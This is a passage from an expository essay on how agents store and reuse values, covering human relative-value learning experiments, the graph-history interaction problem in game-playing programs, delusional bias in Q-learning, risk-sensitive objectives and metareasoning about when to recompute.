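Here V is the first nonzero payoff the person sees in the context, and it then stays fixed. In the pair that can win 10 cents, V is 0.1, so a win becomes 1 and no win becomes 0. In the pair that can lose €1, V is −1, so a loss becomes −1 + 1 = 0 and avoiding a loss becomes 0 + 1 = 1. Winning 10 cents, winning €1 and avoiding a loss therefore count as equal successes.

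A person who learned only from these numbers would value the better symbol in every pair equally, and the participants did not go that far. They fitted best with a hybrid, in which the person learns from

ω × r_rel + (1 − ω) × r

The weight ω (omega) is 0 for someone who learns only the amounts of money and 1 for someone who learns only relative values. Its average was 0.50. With that weight, the formula gives the following long-run values:

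| Symbol | Expected value in euros | Relative value | Hybrid value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of winning €1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of winning €1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of winning 10 cents | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 25% chance of winning 10 cents | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 25% chance of losing 10 cents | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 75% chance of losing 10 cents | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
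| 25% chance of losing €1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of losing €1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The hybrid ranks the best and worst symbols correctly but mixes up those in between. In the transfer test, people chose the 75% chance of winning 10 cents in 71% of the trials in which it appeared, but chose the 25% chance of winning €1 in only 41%, although it was worth more than three times as much. They also chose the better 10-cent loss symbol more often than the worse 10-cent win symbol, even though the first lost money on average and the second made money. People also made both errors when choosing directly between the two symbols.

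An agent doesn't need to rely mostly on relative values to make the first of these errors. The hybrid value of the 75% chance of 10 cents is 0.075 + 0.675ω, which is greater than 0.25 whenever ω is more than about 0.26. (This figure depends on measuring money in euros. If the formula used cents, the same weight would make the relative part negligible.)

The test included every possible pairing of the eight symbols, so it could have revealed a preference cycle. But the hybrid model, which assigns one value to each symbol, reproduced the pattern of choices well, including the errors. The results are therefore best described as a stable misranking of the symbols.

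Relative learning developed gradually. A model that learned only amounts of money predicted people's choices better than a purely relative model in the first half of the learning trials, but worse in the second half. The weight on relative values was also higher in the experiment that sometimes showed what the rejected symbol would have paid, and among people who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs. People relied more on relative values when they knew more about the task, which is surprising if these values are just a crude shortcut.

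People with higher weights learned the 10-cent pairs better and did worse in the transfer test. We would expect this if relative values help within a context and hurt outside it, but it is not independent evidence, because Bavard and colleagues estimated the weights from the participants' choices.

*A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) similarly combines two versions of each reward, one rescaled to the range of the whole experiment and the other to the range of the current trial. The first version keeps a common scale, so the size of any error again depends on the weight of the second.

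### A bonus for choosing the best option

Molinaro and Collins think that people may not be rescaling rewards at all. On their account, a person has the goal of choosing the best option available and gets some satisfaction from succeeding, in addition to the reward itself. The person learns from

ω × g + (1 − ω) × r

where g is 1 if the choice turned out to be the best one available and 0 if it did not. In the experiment with 800 people, the better button in the 1-point pair produced this satisfaction most of the time and the worse button in the 10-point pair rarely did. The bonus can therefore explain the same mistake as range adaptation.

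To separate the two explanations, Molinaro and Collins gave 50 people two sets of three symbols. Each set contained a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants saw each full set 20 times. They also saw the first set's middle symbol 20 times with only the low one, and the second set's middle symbol 20 times with only the high one. Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5. But the first set's middle symbol was the best option available in half of its appearances, while the second set's never was.

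When participants later had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first one 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at about 56 points and the other's at about 39, although both were worth 50. A second sample of 55 people showed the same result. This preference didn't lose them any points when they chose between the two middle symbols, but it also affected choices between symbols of different value. People chose the first middle symbol over a low one 92% of the time and the second only 74%.

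Range adaptation could still explain this if people treated each group of symbols on the screen as its own context. The first middle symbol would then have a value of 1 when shown with the low one, and the second a value of 0 when shown with the high one. Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment in which the unavailable symbol and its points stayed on the screen, and found the same preference. Their other comparisons were less decisive. For the data from Bavard and colleagues, range adaptation fitted slightly more people than the bonus model did (52% against 45%). In that experiment, the bonus model is also mathematically equivalent to the hybrid.

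The two accounts suggest different reasons for the mistake. If people rescale rewards, they have stored the payoff on the wrong scale. If they enjoy choosing correctly, their stored value may accurately record how satisfying an option used to be, but that satisfaction depended on what else was available at the time. In the final test, the two middle symbols were equally good, so the first one's past successes were no reason to choose it.

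Each symbol in these experiments belonged to one learning context, but a cycle could arise if an agent stored separate values for the same option in different contexts. Suppose option M has a value of 1 in one context and 0 in another, while X and Y have single values of 0.5 and 0.25. If X reminds the agent of M's first context and Y reminds it of the second, the agent will choose M over X, X over Y, and Y over M.

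### Repeated choices as a rival explanation

An option that is clearly better than its partner is also one that people choose again and again. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that this repetition explains most of the apparent effects of relative values. In their model, people learn the actual rewards and also develop a bias towards whatever they have chosen before. After each choice, the bias B changes as follows:

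- For the chosen option, B ← B + η × (1 − B)
- For the other options in the context, B ← B + η × (0 − B)

The rate η (eta) determines how fast the bias changes. When making a choice, the person adds each option's bias to its stored reward and compares the totals. This resembles the account of habits as links that grow stronger through repetition, except that the bias can also weaken.

In most of the experiments described so far, repetition and relative value predict the same choices. Klein and colleagues' participants found it easy to choose between the 60% and 10% symbols and hard to choose between the 80% and 70% symbols, so they had probably chosen the 60% symbol more consistently than the 80% one. In Molinaro and Collins's experiment, the first middle symbol was the right choice in 20 trials and the second in none. This experiment is evidence against range adaptation, but it does not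 show whether people preferred the first symbol because choosing it had been a success or because they had chosen it so often.

Wagner and colleagues separated the explanations by changing how often people saw each pair. They first confirmed the usual effect with 94 people who saw both pairs equally often. Given two equally good symbols, 73% chose the one whose partner had been much worse. In another experiment, 49 people saw a pair with chances of 70% and 50% in 50 trials, and a pair with chances of 70% and 40% in 30 trials. Relative learning predicts a preference for the 70% symbol from the second pair, because it had the worse partner. But 71% chose the 70% symbol from the first pair, which they had seen and chosen more often.

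Repetition has this effect only if the bias builds up slowly. If η is 0.02 and someone always chooses the same symbol, the bias reaches 0.64 after 50 trials but only 0.45 after 30. With a much higher rate, both would be close to 1. Slow learning about rewards could produce a similar preference, because a stored value that starts at zero also gets closer to its target with more trials, but Wagner and colleagues found that their model fitted the data better than one that learned only from rewards. The two pairs also differed less in contrast than those in the first experiment, so repetition had a smaller effect of relative value to counteract.

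Each group's choices in these two experiments show a bias between two equally good options. The groups' opposite preferences are not a context reversal, because different people took part in each experiment.

In two further experiments, the pairs had chances of 60% and 40%, and of 76% and 56%. The better symbol in each pair led by 20 percentage points, so a person who had learned only differences would be indifferent between the two better symbols. When the task made the 76% symbol easy to identify, 83% of people later chose it over the 60% symbol. When early results made it harder to identify, people chose the two symbols about equally often during learning and later split evenly between them. The first result counts against purely relative learning but would also fit ordinary learning from rewards. The second fits repetition better, although that experiment had only 30 people.

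Wagner and colleagues also looked for the effect across their nine new experiments and six earlier data sets. Among pairs of options with equal expected values, people tended to prefer the one they had chosen more often, with a correlation of 0.62. In the data from Bavard and colleagues, whenever people favoured a losing symbol over a winning one, they had chosen the losing symbol more often during learning. But these correlations cannot show that repetition caused the preference, because someone who learned relative values would also choose the relatively better option more often.

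Klein and colleagues had already tested this explanation and found that how often people had chosen a symbol did not significantly predict their choices after the switch, but their samples were small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect. In a larger analysis, Wagner and colleagues found strong evidence for an effect of repetition in some groups of comparisons. They found almost no evidence for or against an effect in two other groups, where few choices were available.

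Repetition can't be the whole explanation for the bias, because the bias can appear before people have made any choices. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) asked people to learn the values of three options and report them before choosing between any of them. The reported values already depended on the context. Repetition may still account for much of the bias in experiments where people learn by choosing. Wagner and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, which suggests that repetition affects the values people report as well as what they do.

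### When relative values are worth the errors

Rescaling is useful when an agent cannot represent small differences precisely. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. Suppose one can reliably signal 100 different levels. If these cover 0 to €10, each step is worth 10 cents, and the neuron cannot distinguish an option worth 7.5 cents from one worth 2.5. If they cover 0 to 10 cents, each step is worth a tenth of a cent, and the neuron can easily distinguish the two. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) applies this reasoning to choices between single items and bundles of items. It proposes that brain regions that represent value switch scales between single items and bundles, even when the two alternate at random, to distinguish the values in each context as well as possible.

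Rescaling also helps if there is a fixed amount of noise in the agent's choices. In the model that Bavard and colleagues used, the chance of choosing the better of two options is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/β))

where d is the difference between their stored values and β (beta) is the amount of noise. Take a β of 0.15, about the average they estimated. For the pair that wins €1, the difference is 0.5, and the agent chooses correctly 97% of the time. For the pair that wins 10 cents, the difference is only 0.05, and the agent is right 58% of the time. Range adaptation makes the difference 0.5 in both pairs, which brings the second figure up to 97% as well.

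These arguments justify rescaling a reward to learn from it, but they don't justify forgetting the scale afterwards, since the agent could preserve it by storing two extra numbers for each context. Whether those numbers are worth storing depends on whether the agent expects to need them. Bavard and colleagues told participants about the transfer test only after they had finished learning, and no money depended on the test. A participant who expected the pairs to stay together would have had no use for the scale.

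Some evidence suggests that people store more than relative values when they have a reason to. Molinaro and Collins describe a study by Juechems and colleagues in which people relied less on relative values after facing choices that mixed options from different contexts. Hayes and Wedell interrupted learning with questions, and found that people asked to estimate how much an option would pay were less affected by context than people asked how they felt about it.

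Preferences can also depend on the options present at the moment of choice. Adding an option that nobody wants can change which of the others people prefer, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a study by Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth almost the same on average. Wedell sometimes added a 78% chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the first gamble, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects. In about 20% of cases, people chose whichever gamble was clearly better than the added one, and so switched when the added one changed. This is a true context reversal, because the same person ranks the same two gambles differently depending on the third option.

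Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that such switches can be the best response to noisy calculations. Their agent roughly estimates each gamble's expected value. It also compares the gambles directly to see which has the higher chance of winning and which has the higher prize. It then chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given everything it has observed.

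The added gamble matters because learning that an option is better than it raises the agent's estimate of that option. Suppose the values of three options are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the agent cannot measure any of them. Its best estimate of each is 1/2. If it then learns that the first is better than the third, its best estimate of the first rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws. Its estimate of the second is still 1/2, so it should choose the first. If it had instead learned that the second was better than the third, it should have chosen the second.

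In Howes and colleagues' simulations, an agent that used both kinds of observation earned more than one that used only its rough estimates. It reversed its preferences whenever those estimates were noisy, and never when they were exact. The model also correctly predicted no effect when the added gamble had a lower prize than both others and so favoured neither. However, the benefit depends on the kinds of gambles the agent expects. If higher prizes almost always came with proportionally lower chances, all gambles would be worth about the same and the reversals would disappear.

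The argument covers reversals caused by options on the current menu, where the agent's goals stay the same and only its evidence changes. It does not directly cover transfer tests, where an option no longer appears with its old partner. We could extend it by supposing the agent has forgotten the reward amounts and remembers only which button was better in each pair. If it had no reason to think one pair gave larger rewards, the winner of either pair would be a better bet than the loser of the other, so it should take the 75% chance of 1 over the 25% chance of 10. The choice would then be a sensible use of what the agent remembers, but this would not show that it was right to forget that one pair's rewards were ten times as large.

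## Stored values that leave out part of the situation

An agent that stores relative values loses the scale of the original rewards. If the key it uses to look up those values leaves out something that affects the best choice, it also loses part of the situation. Two situations that require different actions then share one entry, which can't be right for both.

### A junction with two right answers

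Suppose an agent wants to finish a game with at least 10 points and doesn't care about its score otherwise. It makes its last choice at a junction, where it can take 3 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of 8 points or nothing. If it arrives with 7 points, the sure 3 brings it to 10, while the gamble works only half the time. If it arrives with 2 points, the sure 3 leaves it at 5, so only the gamble gives it a chance.

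An agent whose key is just "the junction" can store only one answer, which will be wrong in one of these cases:

| What the agent stores | Chance of success with 7 points | Chance of success with 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the sure 3" | 100% | 0% |
| "Gamble" | 50% | 50% |
| One answer for each score | 100% | 50% |

If the agent arrives with 7 points as often as with 2, either answer alone succeeds in half of all games. Storing both answers raises this to 75%.

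More experience doesn't solve the problem, because a Q-learner with the short key learns an average over all its visits. If it has 7 points on 80% of visits, its value for the sure 3 approaches 0.8 and its value for the gamble approaches 0.5. If the route to the junction then changes so that it has 7 points on only 20% of visits, the correct average for the sure 3 falls to 0.2, even though the junction hasn't changed.

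The short key also makes earlier choices worse. Suppose one road to the junction collects 7 points on the way and another collects 2. The agent has a 100% chance of success if it arrives with 7 points and a 50% chance if it arrives with 2. But it has only one value for the junction, so it has no reason to prefer the better road.

An agent that stores an answer for each score avoids these mistakes, but it can look inconsistent to someone who can't see the score. It might take the 3 points one day and the gamble the next. If u is the utility of the points on offer and u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that u(3) is larger than 0.5 × u(8), and the second implies the reverse. The agent with a single stored answer looks consistent because it always chooses the same way, even though it succeeds less often.

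A hidden score can even produce a cycle. Add a third option, a 90% chance of 5 points, and suppose the agent chooses between two options at a time:

- With 7 points, it takes the sure 3 over the chance of 8.
- With 2 points, it takes the chance of 8 over the chance of 5, which could bring it only to 7.
- With 5 points, it takes the chance of 5 over the sure 3, which would leave it at 8.

The agent's ranking is transitive at any given score, so a dealer who met it at the junction could not run the money pump. Its choices will look intransitive to an observer who records the options but not the score.

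### Positions with a past

Game-playing programs have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same chess position, so a program stores each position's score in a cache called a transposition table. *The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985) reports that these tables typically made programs at least twice as fast. But a chess position's value can depend on how the players reached it. For example, a player whose king has moved can no longer castle, and a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Most programs included castling rights in the key but left out the list of earlier positions. The programmers of Chess 4.5 knew this was incorrect but decided the effect was small enough to ignore.

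Andrew Palay first described the resulting errors in 1983, and researchers call them the graph-history interaction problem. Kishimoto and Müller (2004), in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*, illustrate it with a small graph of positions. Suppose White is trying to force a win and Black is trying to prevent it:

| Position | Player to move | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
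| A (start) | White | B or C |
| B | Black | D or E |
| C | Black | F |
| D | – | White has lost |
| E | White | H or G |
| F | White | H |
| G | – | White has won |
| H | Black | E |

Repeating a position counts as a failure for White, as in a chess problem where White must force checkmate. White can win by moving to C. Black then has to move to F, White moves to H, Black has to move to E, and White moves to G.

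A program that examines B first can miss this win. It searches the route from B to E to H. Black's only move from H goes back to E, which has already occurred, so the program stores H as a loss for White. Black can also move from B to D, so the program stores B as a loss. Then it tries C, which leads to F and H. It looks up H, finds the stored loss and scores C as a loss too. The stored loss was correct for a game that had already passed through E. On the route through C, E is a new position, and White can go on to G.

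A local check could catch this error. White can win from E by moving to G, and Black's only move from H is to E, so the entry for H should be a win for White. But no single entry for H is correct under some rules, such as the versions of Go's rules that forbid any move that repeats an earlier position. Suppose that a player with no legal move loses, and that G is now a loss for White. If the game reaches H through E, Black can't go back to E, so White wins. If it reaches H through F, Black can move to E. White can't legally return to H, so White has to move to G and loses.

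In Campbell's example, White can win a chess endgame by moving the king to a5 and then to a6. The program first tries moving the king to b5 and then to a6. From there, it finds nothing better than returning to b5, which repeats a position, so it stores the position with the king on a6 as a draw. When it later reaches the same position through a5, it looks up the draw and misses the win, although it was searching deeply enough to find it.

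The rules of chess only partly explain this mistake. Campbell's program went wrong because it treated the first repetition as a draw to save time, then stored the result as if it applied however the position was reached. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that adding or removing draws by repetition does not change which positions are won, because a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. A perfect table therefore doesn't need the list of earlier positions to record who can win, provided the count of repetitions starts afresh.

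### Remedies for forgotten history

The most direct remedy is to store a separate entry for every path to a position. Kishimoto and Müller report that when other researchers did this to solve Go on a 4×4 board, their searches became over 1,000 times larger.

Campbell proposed not storing scores that the program finds inside a loop of repeated positions. A loop of four moves affects only four positions, so the program loses little information. This method works when the program examines the repeating route first. Campbell found no way to detect the opposite error, in which the program stores a correct score from a route without repetition and reuses it on a route where a repetition would change the result.

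Programs for solving problems in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, used a similar remedy. Kishimoto and Müller (2005) explain in *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search* that these programs did not store losses that depended on repetition. Every win the programs found was correct, but there were some lost positions they could not prove were lost.

Ignoring the problem seemed reasonable for chess, because Palay found it in only 3 of 300 test positions and Campbell saw no significant difference between programs with and without remedies. Most chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, which happens to avoid most of these errors. Programs that follow the most promising lines first make such errors more often.

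In Kishimoto and Müller's 2004 remedy, if a proof that a position is won or lost involves a repetition, the program labels the result with the path that led there. When it reaches the position by another path, it replays the moves from the old proof and reuses the result if they still work. Otherwise, it treats the position as new. Results that involve no repetition are valid for every path, so they need no label. The label is a 64-bit number calculated from the moves and their order, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the path.

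Kishimoto and Müller tested this on 200 checkers positions. With a search method designed to prove wins and losses, a program that ignored history reached a verdict on 144 positions, 18 of them wrongly. The program with the remedy solved 143, all correctly, and examined slightly fewer positions on the problems both versions solved. It replayed old proofs about 244,000 times and rejected the stored result in about 87,000 of those replays. With alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, ignoring history gave 8 wrong verdicts out of 111.

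In Go, the program that ignored history reached the right verdicts, but a few of its proofs were incorrect. The remedy made alpha-beta search examine 2.5% more positions. It guarantees that proven wins and losses are correct only if the program keeps every proven result in memory, and the program's estimates for undecided positions can still be wrong. According to Müller's web page, *The Graph History Interaction (GHI) Problem*, the method played an important part in solving checkers in 2007.

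KataGo, a Go program, uses a key that includes only recent history. Its author, lightvector, explains the rule in the forum discussion *Katago's Inefficient Reversion*. Suppose the stone a player has just placed belongs to a group of S stones, and the empty areas touching that group contain E points. Any loop of positions that includes this move must last at least S + E turns. When S + E is more than 11, KataGo drops all earlier history from the key. Most moves in the opening and middle of a game touch large empty areas, so the key is usually little more than the current board.

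This rule could in theory merge two positions that need different values, but lightvector knew of no case where that had affected the best play. Another participant said that the largest S + E anyone had found in a loop was 8. According to KataGo's release notes, merging positions improved its play by between 0 and nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and settings. A player with a 100-point advantage is expected to score about 64%.

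*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a project that used exact keys instead. Two positions counted as the same only if they also matched in castling rights, the count towards a draw by the fifty-move rule, and any history that could affect a repetition. Almost no positions matched, so the search was close to a tree in which no two paths meet. Sharing results avoided 0.02% of the neural network's evaluations at 1,000 searches and 0.18% at 10,000, while the extra bookkeeping made the program more than 8% slower. The network was untrained, and a trained one might reach the same positions more often.

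### Future choices that cannot go together

A stored value can also leave out an assumption about the future. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) showed that this happens when Q-learning uses a learned function instead of a table. An action's value depends on what the agent will do next, but the function may be unable to represent all the later choices its values assume. The paper called the resulting error delusional bias.

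The example has four states in a row, and the agent starts in state 1. In each state, it can stop or go on. Going on moves the agent to the next state, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the game. Stopping also ends the game, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and then has a 10% chance of sending the agent to state 4. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The best policy is to go on every time, which gives a total reward of 2.

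A table would have eight separate Q-values, but this agent calculates all eight from two weights, x and y:

| State | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The agent prefers going on in state 2 only if x is positive, and in state 3 only if x is negative. It therefore can't go on in both states, so it can't follow the policy worth 2. The best feasible policy is to stop in state 1 and go on if it finds itself in state 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Weights of x = −2 and y = 0.5 produce this policy.

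Q-learning doesn't find it. If the agent gathers experience by taking each action half the time, the weights settle at about x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. The agent still stops in state 1, but in state 4 it values stopping at 0.279 and going on at 0.235, so it stops there too and gives up the 2. This policy is worth only 0.3.

The problem comes from the update the agent makes when it moves from state 2 to state 3. While x is negative, the agent expects to go on from state 3 and values doing so at 0.235. The update therefore raises the estimate for going on from state 2 by moving x towards zero, which lowers the estimates for going on from states 3 and 4. If x became positive, the agent would go on from state 2, but it would then stop in state 3 and never receive the value that the update was based on. Without this update, the weights settle at about −0.43 and 0.29, and the agent correctly goes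 on from state 4.

More data would not remove the bias. A larger network can represent more policies, but any network of fixed size has some combination of choices that it can't represent. The bias can also make the weights grow without limit. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, an agent that ignores the future during training does better in the long run than one that trains with the correct discount factor.

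Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store several values for each action and record the policies for which each value is valid. The algorithm never combines values that assume incompatible choices. This adds the agent's future choices to the key, much as Kishimoto and Müller added the path already taken. Lu and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the best policy the function can represent. In the four-state example, it needed eight groups of policies.

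The paper also tests the new method in small grid worlds, where each estimate was a weighted sum of a few random features. The usual methods produced policies worth nothing in 9 of 10 trials in a four-by-four grid and in all 10 in a five-by-five grid. The new method came close to the best possible result. For a function of fixed size, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of states, but it can still be very large. Checking whether a neural network can represent a set of choices is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

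The algorithms of 2018 kept their values in tables, so they could not handle the large problems for which people use neural networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that needs less computation. It penalises a network during training for preferring different actions from those its earlier updates assumed, and it can train several networks on different assumptions. This improved Q-learning in a range of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and the penalty also helped on its own. Su and colleagues conclude that delusional bias occurs in practice, but the evidence is indirect because such a penalty can also stabilise training in other ways.

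Another response is to adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) argue in *PC-PG* that their method avoids delusional bias because it evaluates the policy the agent is following. The agent can always represent that policy, so the values never assume an impossible combination of choices.

### Objectives that depend on more than the state

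At the junction, adding the score to the key was enough because the agent wanted the highest chance of success. That chance is an average that counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and dynamic programming handles averages well. Some measures of risk are harder to compute step by step. One is conditional value at risk, which is the average of a plan's worst outcomes.

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the average of the worst half of its possible results. It starts with no points and tosses a coin. Heads gives it 20 points and ends the game. Tails leads to the junction, where it chooses between a sure 3 points and an even chance of 8 or nothing.

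Before the toss, the worst half of the results is everything that can happen after tails. The average of that half is 3 if the agent plans to take the sure 3 and (0 + 8) / 2 = 4 if it plans to gamble, so gambling is the better plan. But at the junction, the worst half of the gamble's results is 0, so the sure 3 looks better by the same measure. An agent that works backwards stores "take the sure 3" for the junction and ends up with a plan worth 3. An agent that plans ahead and then reconsiders at the junction abandons its plan, although it has learned nothing unexpected.

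The best plan also depends on what heads would have paid. If heads pays 2 instead of 20 and the agent plans to take the sure 3, the worst half of its outcomes averages 2. If it plans to gamble, the worst half is an equal chance of 0 or 2, which averages 1, so it should plan to take the sure 3. The agent reaches the junction with the same score and options in both games, but the best plan differs because of a payment it didn't receive. A single stored entry for the junction therefore can't be right in both games, even if it includes the score.

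Adding a target to the key solves the problem. Let a result's shortfall be the amount by which it falls below a target t, or 0 if it reaches the target. For any plan, the average of the worst half of the results equals the highest value, over all targets, of

t − 2 × (average shortfall)

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall, so it can work backwards. With heads paying 20 and a target of 8, the sure 3 falls short by 5, while the gamble falls short by 0 or 8, which averages 4, so the agent gambles. Heads has no shortfall, so the average shortfall over the whole game is 2, and the formula gives 8 − 2 × 2 = 4, the value of the better plan. The agent repeats this for other targets and keeps the best result.

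The agent can combine its score and target into one number, the points it still needs, so that one table serves every target. But this can make the table much larger. If the player in the number game earned points equal to the new number on every turn, the total could be anything from 0 to 990, and the table would grow from 1,100 entries to as many as 1,090,100. Rounding the points still needed to the nearest ten would reduce the table to about 110,000 entries, but each turn could then add an error of up to 5 points, or up to 50 over the whole game.

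Some cautious objectives don't need a longer key. Suppose an agent minimises the average of e^(−kX), where X is its final score and a higher k makes it more cautious. The points it already has multiply this average by the same amount for every option, so they don't affect the choice. With k = 0.1, the sure 3 contributes 0.741 and the gamble 0.725, so the agent gambles whether it has 2 points or 7. This agent can use one stored answer for the junction, but its goal is no longer to reach 10.

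### Choosing what to leave out

A longer key needs more memory, and the agent needs more experience to fill in its entries. Suppose an agent visits the junction 1,000 times and tries the gamble every time to estimate how often it pays. If it keeps a single entry for the junction, the estimate's typical error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the key also includes the score, and the visits are spread equally over 100 possible scores, each entry is based on only ten visits and has a typical error of about 16 points. Early in learning, an agent whose key is too short can therefore make better choices than one with an exact key.

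An agent loses nothing by merging situations that call for the same action. At the junction, it only needs to know whether it has at least 7 points, not its exact score. The sure 3 is at least as good as the gamble if it does, and the gamble is at least as good if it doesn't. To choose between roads leading to the junction, the agent needs to distinguish three groups of scores, because a score of 0 or 1 gives no chance of success, 2 to 6 gives a 50% chance, and 7 or more guarantees success.

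These groups depend on the goal. If the agent needed 12 points instead of 10, the sure 3 would be enough only if it already had at least 9, so the old key would wrongly group scores of 7 and 9 together. Changing the stored answers would not fix this, because the agent would no longer have the information to tell the two scores apart.

Few real situations are exactly alike, so merging them introduces some error. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the guarantees for most learning methods depend on the worst mismatch between merged states anywhere in the environment. The guarantee they proved for their own method depends on the average mismatch in the states an optimal policy visits. A commuter who should always cycle can therefore ignore the differences between traffic jams. But the guarantee divides the average mismatch by (1 − γ)³, which multiplies it by 1,000 when γ is 0.9, so even small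 differences on the best route could matter.

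## Deciding when to recompute

Even a table with the right key goes out of date, so an agent has to decide how often to recompute its entries. Recomputing before every choice keeps them correct but saves no work.

Let c be the cost of recomputing a stored value. Suppose that the first decision after a refresh loses nothing, the next loses k because the value is slightly stale, the one after that loses 2k, and so on. If the agent recomputes once every n decisions, the losses between refreshes add up to k × n(n − 1)/2. Adding c and dividing by n gives the average cost per decision:

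c/n + k(n − 1)/2

This is lowest near n = √(2c/k). With c = 50 and k = 1, the agent should recompute every ten decisions:

| Decisions per refresh | Cost of recomputing | Loss from staleness | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

The agent doesn't need to get the schedule exactly right, since refreshing twice or half as often as is ideal adds only 2.5 to the average loss. The ideal time between refreshes grows with the square root of the work needed to recompute an entry, so the agent should keep an entry twice as long if it takes four times as much work to recompute.

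The schedule with the lowest total loss still leaves errors in place. Nine decisions out of ten use a stale value, and the last one before each refresh loses 9. An observer could correctly point out a better choice each time, but to avoid all these losses the agent would have to recompute before every decision, which would raise its average total loss from 9.5 to 50 per decision. If some entries change faster than others, the agent should also refresh them at different times, so its table will usually mix old and new results. This mixture can contain a cycle, as with the stored comparisons between cafés.

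Sometimes the agent should never recompute. Suppose the loss from using an old value stops growing when it reaches 9, perhaps because the agent's options never differ by more than that. If the agent keeps the old value forever, its long-run average loss is 9 per decision. Any schedule of refreshes would give a higher average once the effort of recomputing is included.

### The value of a computation

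A fixed schedule ignores whether a new calculation could change what the agent does. The commuter takes a 30-minute bus because the stored estimate for the bicycle ride is 40 minutes. Suppose the commuter thinks there is a 10% chance that the ride really takes 25 minutes, and that otherwise 40 is right. Checking the map then has a 10% chance of saving 5 minutes per journey, an average of half a minute. If checking takes 2 minutes, it isn't worthwhile for a single journey, but it is for more than four, because the commuter can store the answer and reuse it.

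A commuter who was certain of the 40 minutes would see no value in checking. The error could then last indefinitely, because the agent decides whether to check an entry partly by how much it trusts that entry.

James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations in this way in 1968. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, that developed the idea. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value. It is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing this involves. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then takes the action that looks best.

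Deciding when to recompute is itself a many-step decision problem. The states are the agent's possible beliefs and the actions are computations. Each computation uses resources but otherwise changes only the agent's beliefs. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) call this the myopic policy in *Selecting Computations* and show that it tends to stop too early, because changing the agent's mind often takes more than one computation.

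For example, suppose an agent can take a certain 0.7 points or an option that gives 1 point with an unknown probability, where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but loses 0.005 points each time. Before any simulations, its best estimate of that option's value is 1/2. One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so the myopic policy runs no simulations. But two successes, which have a 1/3 chance of happening, would raise it to 3/4. A plan to run a second simulation only if the first succeeds therefore gains 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017 points on average. It uses only 0.0075 points on average, because half the time the agent stops after one simulation. Hay and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the optimal policy in this example never runs more than 39 simulations.

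Other problems have no such limit, and an optimal agent can lose more by computing than it could have gained from a better decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. Knowing the second option's success rate would be worth 1/12 of a point, or about 0.083. If each simulation deducts 0.001 points and the agent has seen 50 successes and 50 failures, it has already lost 0.1. But the results cancel out, so the agent knows no more about the second option than it did at the start and has just as much reason to continue. Hay and colleagues also prove that such an agent eventually stops with probability 1, and that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the deduction per computation.

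An agent also can't give each option a fixed priority for further thought. In another of their examples, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent knows the value of option C exactly. Finding out the value of A or B subtracts 0.2 from the agent's final payoff. If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first. B is the best choice on average and beats C even at its worst, so examining B alone wouldn't change the agent's choice. Examining A could, because A might be worth more than B's average of 1. If C is worth 1, the agent should examine B first, because it can fall back on C if B turns out badly. The value of C therefore affects which of the other two the agent should examine first, even though it gives no information about their values.

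### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Before checking the map, the commuter has to estimate how likely the stored travel time is to be wrong, and could ask whether that estimate is worth making. If every decision to think required an earlier decision to think, the agent would never start thinking.

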